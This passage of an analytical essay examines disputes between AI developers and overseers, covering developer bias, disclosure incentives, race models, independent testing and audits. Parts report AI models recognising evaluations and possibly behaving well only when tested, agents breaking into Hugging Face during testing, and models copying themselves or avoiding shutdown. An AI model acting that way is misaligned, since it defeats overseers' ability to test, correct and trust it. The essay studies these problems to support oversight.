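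Feynman suggested that the managers gave their figure either to reassure the government and protect their funding, or because they believed it, having heard too little from their own engineers. Misrepresentation or poor communication could therefore explain the figure, so the case does not prove that the managers read the evidence in a biased way. People also remember this case because it ended in disaster, and governments rarely appoint commissions to investigate cases where worried engineers turned out to be wrong.

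Whatever the cause, an outsider who asked only NASA's managers for an estimate would have been badly misled. An overseer can guard against this by asking a developer's engineers and executives separately for their probabilities. Widely differing answers would be a warning even if the overseer could not tell who was right.

### Selection without bias

Harmful releases can happen even if no developer is biased. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described why in their 2016 article "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity". If several parties can each take a step alone that affects everyone, and each makes some error in judging whether the step is worthwhile, then whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic of them.

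Suppose five developers have built similar systems, all of them unsafe, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

With ten developers, the chance is 65%. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance falls back towards 10%.

An overseer in this position hears only from developers that want to release a system, so it will find them too confident. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. This assumption is therefore more plausible for developers seeking approval than for developers in general.

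Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position should lean towards what the group would decide. They can share their reasons before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can correct its own judgment, as a careful bidder does at an auction, knowing that the winner is probably the one who overestimated the prize most. Or they can defer to a vote or a common authority, even when they privately disagree with it.

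The correction can be large. Suppose every developer starts with a 0.90 probability that its system is safe, and its assessment is right nine times in ten whether or not the system is safe. A favourable assessment raises the odds of safety from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. If the developer then learns that a rival independently assessed an equivalent system and got an unfavourable result, the odds fall back to 9 to 1. A second such result from another rival lowers them to even, or 0.50, far below the developer's release threshold of 0.80.

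A vote is even more effective at stopping unsafe systems. If release required at least three of the five developers to judge the system safe, the chance of releasing an unsafe one would fall from 41% to 0.9%. But a vote also stops some safe systems. If each developer recognised a safe system only 60% of the time, a majority would approve it in 68% of cases, whereas at least one would release it in 99% of cases if each could act alone.

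Each remedy has problems. A rival may hold back because its product isn't ready, in which case the delay isn't evidence about safety. One developer may have better safeguards than the others, so its release may be less risky than theirs. A majority can share a mistake that a lone dissenter has noticed, and competing companies that agree on when to launch may violate competition law. The curse also works in reverse when several overseers can each block a release. If five agencies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe system, together they will block 41% of safe systems.

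### Why officials may be too cautious

Officials who refuse a release may do so to avoid blame, whatever they believe about safety. When an approved product injures people, the victims are easy to identify, and legislators and reporters ask who signed the approval. People who would have benefited from a product that never reached them often don't know it. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals, but he could find none about a failure to approve. Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin in 1982, later recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews typically took more than two years. His supervisor was reluctant to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

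Blame can make an official less willing to approve a release without making them think the system is more dangerous. An official who takes the full blame for a harmful release, but gets credit for only a quarter of the benefit of a safe one, weighs a loss of 1,900 against a gain of 25 instead of 100. The probability of safety they need before approving the release then rises from 0.95 to 0.987. They would still refuse if the developer's private test persuaded them that the probability was 0.98, as the developer believes. The developer might call them pessimistic, although both now give the same probability. One way to detect this problem is to have technical staff state a probability before anyone decides whether to release the system.

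Research on drug regulation has found officials both too cautious and not cautious enough. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund faster reviews. "Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA" (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. On these figures, reviews before 1992 were too slow. But "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before the new review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems after approval than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Both findings could be right, since faster reviews may save lives overall while a rush before each deadline lets through some drugs that needed a closer look.

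A single standard can also be too strict for one product and too lax for another. Clinical trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which figure would do patients the least expected harm. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, but between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. An AI overseer could make both errors by demanding the same assurance for a system that defends hospital networks as for one that writes advertisements.

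The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug mostly endangers the patients who take it, while an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it, which justifies more caution. But political pressure can discourage caution, because officials whose government wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may face more criticism for a delay than a drug reviewer would.

### When bias pays

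Optimism can get a developer better terms, which may be one reason it persists. Suppose the two sides are again dividing a stake of 100, and a contest costs each of them 15. The developer's true chance of winning is 0.5, but the overseer thinks it is 0.4. If they settle halfway between the least the developer would accept and the most the overseer would concede, a more optimistic developer gets a larger share, up to a point.

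| Developer's belief | Least it accepts | Most the overseer concedes | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 55 | No deal; the contest is really worth 35 |

The developer gains 10 by raising its belief from 0.5 to 0.7. If it becomes any more optimistic, there are no terms that both sides would accept, and the developer loses 20.

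The best amount of bias is smaller when the developer is unsure what the overseer thinks. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to put the developer's chance at 0.4, and concede up to 55, or at 0.3, and concede up to 45. An accurate developer then receives 42.5 on average, and one that believes its chance is 0.6 receives 47.5. A developer that believes its chance is 0.7 receives only 45, because it ends up in a contest half the time.

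A developer gains from optimism only if the overseer knows how confident it is, since otherwise the overseer would have no reason to offer more. The confidence must also be sincere, because a developer that only pretends to believe its chance of winning is 0.7 would settle for less if pressed, while one that believes it would go to court. Investors who understood this might prefer an optimistic chief executive to an accurate one. The overseer can gain in the same way from officials who are too sure of their legal powers. But if the developer puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the overseer puts it at 0.3, the developer wants at least 55 and the overseer concedes at most 45. They then go to a contest and get 35 each on average, when two accurate parties would have settled for 50 each.

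Bias about the chance of winning in court is different from bias about safety. A developer that believes its system is safe with probability 0.98, when the evidence supports only 0.70, expects to gain 90 from release but should expect to lose 50. If the same mistake makes it confident of winning in court, it may get better terms for a release that it would be better off not making.

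## Does sharing information reduce conflict?

Sharing information reduces conflict when one side has evidence about safety that the other lacks but could check. It does little when both sides have seen the same evidence and started from different priors. It can increase the danger if it shows competing developers how close they are to each other.

### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose the developer has run a test with four equally likely results, which put the probability that the system is safe at 0.98, 0.94, 0.86 or 0.82. The overseer's estimate before it learns the result is the average of these, 0.90. All four are above the developer's release threshold of 0.80, so the developer wants to release the system whatever the result. Suppose also that the overseer allows wider access the more confident it is that the system is safe, and that the developer can withhold the result but cannot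 falsify it.

If developers never reported results, the overseer would learn nothing from silence and keep its estimate at 0.90. A developer with a result of 0.98 or 0.94 would then do better by reporting it. But once the overseer knows that developers report those results, it takes silence to mean a result of 0.86 or 0.82.

| Results that developers withhold | Overseer's estimate after silence | Results worth reporting |
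|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 | 0.98 and 0.94 |
| 0.86 and 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.82 | 0.82 | None |

Every developer except the one with the worst result has a reason to report its result, so a developer that stays silent reveals that its result is the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published this argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) uses the example of a salesman and a buyer, but suggests that the argument could also apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. He proves that the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to each report. The salesman can always reveal everything, so what he chooses to report must leave the buyer's opinion at least as high as the full facts would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low, and because it must also be right on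 average, it can never be too high.

If the overseer only approves or refuses, developers have less reason to report. With a threshold of 0.95, the overseer approves a developer that reports 0.98 and refuses the others whether they report or not. The others may stay silent, but knowing their results would not change its decision.

Evidence that the overseer can check would also prevent the delays described earlier, in which a developer held out for months to prove that its evidence was strong. A developer with strong evidence could show it on the first day, and the overseer would infer that a developer who showed nothing had weak evidence.

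### Why developers stay silent anyway

Milgrom's argument assumes that the overseer can tell when a developer is withholding something. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in his 1985 article "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information". Suppose the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the developer has not been able to run the test. Developers with 0.98 and 0.94 still report, but silence may now come from a developer with no result, for which 0.90 is the right estimate. The overseer's estimate after silence is

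(0.50 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.86 + 0.125 × 0.82) / 0.75 = 0.88.

A developer with a result of 0.86 now does better by hiding it. A developer with no result loses two points because others are hiding theirs. If the chance of having no result fell below 20%, developers would also report 0.86, but they would still hide 0.82 unless that chance were zero. Requiring developers to announce each test before they run it would remove the doubt about whether a silent developer has a result, even if they did not have to publish the results.

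A duty to publish results can discourage testing if developers can choose whether to test. Suppose again that half of developers cannot run the test, that the overseer learns of a test only if the developer reports it, and that the developer values each extra point of the overseer's confidence equally. If developers obey a duty to publish, silence means there was no test, so the overseer's confidence stays at 0.90. Testing also gives the developer 0.90 on average, so it won't pay for a test. If developers may hide bad results, the overseer can't tell a hidden result from a missing one, and silence lowers its confidence to 0.88, as before. A developer then expects (0.98 + 0.94 + 0.88 + 0.88)/4 = 0.92 from testing and 0.88 from not testing, so it will test if the test is cheap enough. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in "Quality Testing and Disclosure" (1985). A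 duty to publish therefore works better alongside a duty to test, or with an overseer that refuses untested systems.

Selective reporting is harder to detect, because everything the developer reports is true. Suppose the developer runs ten independent versions of the earlier test, which passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and reports one pass. An unsafe system passes at least one of the ten in 65% of cases, and a safe system almost always does. An overseer that knows about all ten versions would therefore raise its estimate that the system is safe from 0.90 to only 0.93. An overseer that knows only about the reported pass would raise its estimate to 0.988 and approve a system that it should have refused.

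Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the seller's results. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This wary buyer isn't fooled, but learns less than they would from the full set. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) study firms and political campaigners that choose what to tell each person, and find that both sides can sometimes benefit. The effects depend partly on whether the audience is wary.

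### Trade secrets and dangerous evidence

A developer may also withhold good results because a report would reveal how its system works. Robert Verrecchia showed in "Discretionary Disclosure" (1983) that if disclosure harms the discloser, only sufficiently good news is disclosed. Suppose reporting any of the four results hurts the developer as much as a 0.05 drop in the overseer's confidence. A developer with 0.94 still reports, because reporting leaves it with the equivalent of 0.89, while silence would leave it with 0.84. A developer with 0.86 stays silent, because reporting would leave it with the equivalent of 0.81.

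The developer can reduce this drawback by showing the evidence to the overseer in confidence. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that companies may stop giving information to the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, if the institutes mishandle it or share it too widely, unless the law compels the companies to provide it. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance that at least one of ten leaks it is about 18%.

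Some evidence about a model's safety is dangerous to share. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers often have to get it to do so, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that an attacker could use the testers' techniques on similar models. Leaving those details out of a public report makes it safer but harder to check.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, analyse a related problem, in which an AI system gives advice that both a defender and an attacker can read. In one of their examples, the two compete to find a treasure hidden in one of two places. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. With no advice, each expects 1/2. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, it expects 3/4, but if both learn, each expects 1/2 again.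 A developer that publishes a newly found flaw could likewise help attackers as much as defenders. In other games, revealing part of the information helps only the defender. In a safety report, the useful part to reveal might be how often an attack succeeds, without the instructions for carrying it out.

### When the overseer has the secret

An overseer may be unable to explain an order without revealing an intelligence source or a weakness in a power grid. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty between countries. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how AI might attack it, and the country's government would not want a rival to have that knowledge.

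Suppose a developer receives an unexplained order and thinks the evidence behind it is equally likely to be strong or weak. It would put the probability that its system is safe at 0.70 if it saw strong evidence and 0.97 if it saw weak evidence. If the overseer could always reveal strong evidence, the developer would take silence to mean that the evidence was weak. If 60% of strong evidence is classified, the developer's estimate after silence is 0.87. Even if all strong evidence were classified, its estimate would fall only to about 0.84. At either estimate, the developer still wants to release the system and may fight the order, although it would have held back voluntarily if it had seen the strong evidence.

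Secrecy also helps an overseer with weak evidence, because the developer can't tell whether the evidence is being withheld for being weak or for being classified. This makes an order without specifics, such as the one Anthropic said it received in June 2026, hard to interpret. One solution is to show the evidence to someone both sides trust. In some national-security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. They usually cannot discuss that evidence with the party afterwards, so the party must rely on their judgment.

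### Why shared data may leave a gap

Two sides with different priors can agree about which results are good news. Milgrom calls one result more favourable than another if it leads to a higher estimate from every prior. The developer therefore knows which results will raise the overseer's estimate, and has the same reasons to disclose them as before. But full disclosure does not make the two sides' estimates equal, since a shared result multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor. If the developer's last unreported result is twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, it raises an overseer's estimate from 0.90 to only 0.947. The estimate is then still just below the overseer's threshold, and the developer has no more results to disclose.

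Comparing probabilities instead of data may not help either. The agreement theorem discussed earlier requires a common prior, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that whatever makes data hard to share can also make it hard for each party to find out what probabilities the others honestly hold.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tested how far discussion could reduce disagreement about AI risk. It brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing the question online and holding video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results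 from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2024).

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

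The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. But for the median pair, learning the answer to one of these top questions would on average narrow their 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, so answering one group's questions would often not persuade the other. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress mattered little to either group.

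The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others.

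This disagreement seems to come more from different priors than from a lack of shared information. However, FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. A developer and an overseer arguing about one system have a narrower question and may get evidence within months. They may also have private test results to exchange, whereas the groups in 2023 mostly argued over public material.

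AI has advanced a great deal since that study, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The same institute had first found the disagreement in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. A follow-up in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and experts in that tournament had greatly underestimated near-term progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This is a reason to trust both groups' forecasts of AI capabilities less. It may not have brought their views of the long-term risk much closer, because the participants in 2023 had said that many measures of progress would hardly change their minds.

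### When more information does harm

Better information can also make a confrontation more dangerous. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model two sides that each decide how long to hold out while both risk a disaster. A side that gives in gets a payoff of 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster strikes first, both get nothing. In a dispute over releasing an AI system, the disaster might be a public backlash that closes the developer's market and discredits the overseer.

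Suppose that winning is worth an extra 0.5 to each side, and that each day carries a 1% chance of disaster, which costs each side 1. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 2% chance of giving in that day, since a 2% chance of gaining 0.5 offsets a 1% chance of losing 1. In equilibrium each side gives in at that rate, so the daily chance that somebody gives in is about 4%, against a 1% chance of disaster, and 80% of confrontations end peacefully. If winning could instead be worth anything from 0 to 1 to each side, and each side knows only its own value, the chance of a peaceful end rises to 87%, because a side with little to gain gives in early and ends the confrontation.

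If the two sides start out equally well informed, slightly improving one side's information also makes peace more likely, by half as much as improving both sides' would. But if one side starts out better informed, improving only one side's information can make peace less likely. In Sorokin and Winter's example, one side knows exactly what winning is worth to it, and the other knows little more than the average value. The poorly informed side gives in quickly against most opponents, so peace is almost certain. As that side learns more, the chance of peace drops below 87%, then rises back to 87% when both sides are fully informed.

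The result assumes that each side learns only about its own benefit from winning, and that this benefit is unrelated to the other side's. These assumptions could fit a developer working out how much revenue a launch would bring, but they don't fit a safety test, which matters to both sides. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about such cases. Peace in their model also means only that one side gave in. If a poorly informed overseer gives in at once, an unsafe system may reach the public.

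Information about rivals raises a different problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between developers. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

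Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If neither knows either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance by 0.005, but adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, and a weak team takes large risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses as much safety as it can while staying ahead, so a leader that is ahead by only 0.3 sets its safety level at 0.3.

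| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk, nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. But if teams already know their own capabilities, making everyone's public raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. So even in this model, secrecy between rivals is not always safer, and Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build.

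The model assumes that capabilities are independent, that the winner takes everything and that nobody outside the race enforces safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also gives every firm the same payoff after a disaster, as might happen if governments banned the technology. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they said its lessons depended on the results holding up in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but harder if they turn out to be close.

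Sharing research findings can have the opposite effect from revealing who is ahead, by slowing the race between laboratories. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing laboratories get through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months. But sharing findings has this effect only if every laboratory publishes all of them immediately, and publication could also help people who want to misuse them.

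### Which kinds of sharing help

An overseer needs evidence about whether a system is safe, but competing developers do not need to know how capable it is. Safety evidence is hard to separate from information about capability, because a test for dangerous abilities also measures capability. Developers can avoid part of this problem by reporting confidentially to the overseer. The overseer must also be able to check the reports, which is the purpose of independent testing.

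| Source of the dispute | What to share | Where sharing falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Private test results | The results and a list of all tests run | Public reports may have to omit secrets and dangerous details |
| Different priors | Past forecasts and their outcomes, and which future results would change each side's mind | Both sides have already used the data they share |
| Different stakes | Estimates of harm and benefit | The developer may still bear only part of the harm |
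| Different views of who would win a contest | Legal grounds and the evidence for them | Some grounds may be classified |

Sharing information can also start a conflict. Suppose the overseer puts the probability that a system is safe at 0.96 and is about to approve it, but a private test has lowered the developer's estimate to 0.90. If the developer says nothing, it releases the system without conflict. If it reports the result, the overseer may also move to 0.90. If that is high enough for the developer but too low for the overseer, the developer still wants to release the system and the overseer refuses. The report then causes a conflict, even though it helps the overseer make a better decision by its own standards.

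## What can independent testing and verification settle?

Independent testing can settle a dispute about safety if both sides accept the test and few unsafe systems pass it. If an outside tester reports every result, the overseer no longer has to rely on the developer's account or wonder what it left out. But the overseer then has to trust the tester, so it matters who chooses the tester, who pays and how much of the system the tester can see.

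### What outsiders can check

| Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model with its safeguards switched off, and enough time and computing power to get its best work out of it |
| Do the safeguards hold? | The system as users will meet it, permission to attack it, and preferably details of how the safeguards work |
| What has already gone wrong? | Incident logs, records of what the model did, and staff to interview |
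| Is the released system the one that passed? | A fingerprint of the model's weights before and after release, and the settings of every safeguard around it |

Testing with limited access or time can make a dangerous model look harmless. A tester who sees only the public version may conclude that the model can't do something it merely refuses to do, and one who has only a few days may miss what attackers would find in months.

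Checking incident records requires the most access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent six days on site at OpenAI to find out why. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so investigators can draw the wrong conclusions from logs even if the developer hands over everything. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

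A developer can compute a hash of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. The tester can then compare the hashes of the tested and released models to check that they are the same, without keeping a copy. But the same weights can behave differently behind different safeguards. Anthropic warns that the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 might change as the company learns how they work in practice. If a system is safe only because of its safeguards, someone has to keep checking them after release.

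### How good a test has to be

The test used earlier passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Given its result, both sides favour releasing a system that passes and holding back one that fails.

If the false-pass rate is instead 60%, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). The overseer's odds rise from 9 to 1 to 14.25 to 1, a probability of 0.934, so it still refuses. A failure divides the odds by 8, because 5% of safe systems fail and 40% of unsafe ones do. The developer's odds fall from 49 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, so it still wants to release.

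For a pass to satisfy the overseer, it must raise the odds from 9 to 1 to at least 19 to 1. If *f* is the false-pass rate, this requires

9 × 0.95/*f* ≥ 19, or *f* ≤ 0.45.

For a failure to stop the developer, it must cut the odds from 49 to 1 to 4 to 1 or less:

49 × 0.05/(1 − *f*) ≤ 4, or *f* ≤ 0.39.

Between 39% and 45%, a pass ends the dispute and a failure doesn't.

| False-pass rate | Overseer after a pass | Developer after a failure | What the test settles |
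|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.988, approves | 0.73, withholds | The dispute, whatever the result |
| 40% | 0.955, approves | 0.803, still wants release | The dispute, if the system passes |
| 60% | 0.934, refuses | 0.86, still wants release | Nothing |

The 45% limit on the false-pass rate applies only to an overseer that starts at 0.90. The limit falls to 20% for an overseer that starts at 0.80 and to 5% for one that starts at 0.50, so a test that satisfies one overseer may not be accurate enough for another.

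How often a test fails safe systems also matters, mainly to the developer. Suppose the false-pass rate is 10% but the test fails 20% of safe systems instead of 5%. After a failure, the developer still thinks the system is safe with probability 0.92, and can reasonably attribute the failure to an overly strict test. At this false-pass rate, a failure stops this developer from deploying only if the test fails no more than about 7% of safe systems.

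The two sides may not need many known unsafe systems to estimate the false-pass rate. If the true rate were 45%, six unsafe systems would all fail the test only 3% of the time, so six failures out of six would be good evidence that the rate is below 45%. Finding six is difficult because few AI systems have caused serious harm, and a flaw that testers plant in a model on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

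The parties should also agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Afterwards each knows which reading would help it.

### When a model recognises the test

Since 2025, researchers have found that AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Developers have since replaced the models in that study with more capable ones.

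A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem if it behaves well when it detects one and differently afterwards. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its developer. METR thought that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as intended. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that it had missed more.

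Suppose an unsafe system has a probability *r* of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, and otherwise passes 10% of the time. The false-pass rate is then

*r* + 0.10 × (1 − *r*).

This exceeds 45% once *r* is above 0.39. An overseer that thinks recognition is more likely than that should refuse the system even after a pass. If *r* is 0.50, repeating the test can't change that decision. More passes can rule out an unsafe system that doesn't recognise the test, but not one that does, so they can at most double the overseer's odds of 9 to 1, and it needs 19 to 1. A failure is also weaker evidence, because fewer unsafe systems fail, and it would leave the developer at 0.84, still above its threshold.

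One alternative is to observe the model in real use. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An overseer deciding whether to allow a release has no record of public use to consult. A staged release can provide part of that record, although a model might behave differently with a few vetted partners than with the public.

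### When companies pay their own auditors

A false pass can also come from the tester. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with that regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new audit system and left the others to choose and pay their auditors as before.

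The existing system had rules against cheating. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

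Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut this figure by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants that neither chose nor paid them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

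Under the old system, the colleges found 44% of readings over the limit, so auditors passed about 29/44, or 65%, of the readings that should have failed. Under the new system, this false-pass rate was about 14%. Both figures are slight underestimates if auditors also reported some clean readings as violations. If an AI auditor had these false-pass rates and passed 95% of safe systems, the overseer's probability that an AI system is safe, after a pass, would be 0.93 with the old rate and 0.98 with the new one. The overseer would refuse deployment in the first case and approve it in the second. Gujarat's regulator had drawn a similar conclusion and gave the audit reports it received only a cursory review.

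Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where a bad result led to penalties.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also caution that the results may differ in other industries. In AI, few people have the skills to test the most advanced models, so there would be few auditors to assign at random. Dangerous capabilities are also harder to measure than pollution. But an overseer could copy the repeat visits by paying a second tester to redo a random fifth of the first tester's work, if the developer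 had to give both testers the same access.

### Safety cases and outside reviews

No single test covers every way a system could cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, following an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. For AI, "Safety Cases" (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

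A safety case can show the two sides exactly where they disagree. Suppose release causes serious harm only if the model can carry out a certain attack and its safeguards fail to stop it.

| | Developer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Model can carry out the attack | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Safeguards fail, if it can | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Release causes serious harm | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| System is safe | 0.98 | 0.90 |

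The developer and the overseer agree about the model and disagree only about the safeguards. The overseer would approve if new evidence led it to halve either of its first two figures, which would lower the risk to 0.05. But a test of the safeguards would address their disagreement directly, and it might show the developer that its own figure of 0.10 is too low.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important, which readers of the public version cannot do.

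The reviews show that an outsider can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

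An overseer can learn more from such a review than from a simple endorsement. If METR had only announced that it agreed, the overseer might have counted the survey and METR's opinion as two pieces of evidence, even though the survey was worth very little. But METR published its verdict after the model was already public, so the review could inform decisions about later models but not the original release.

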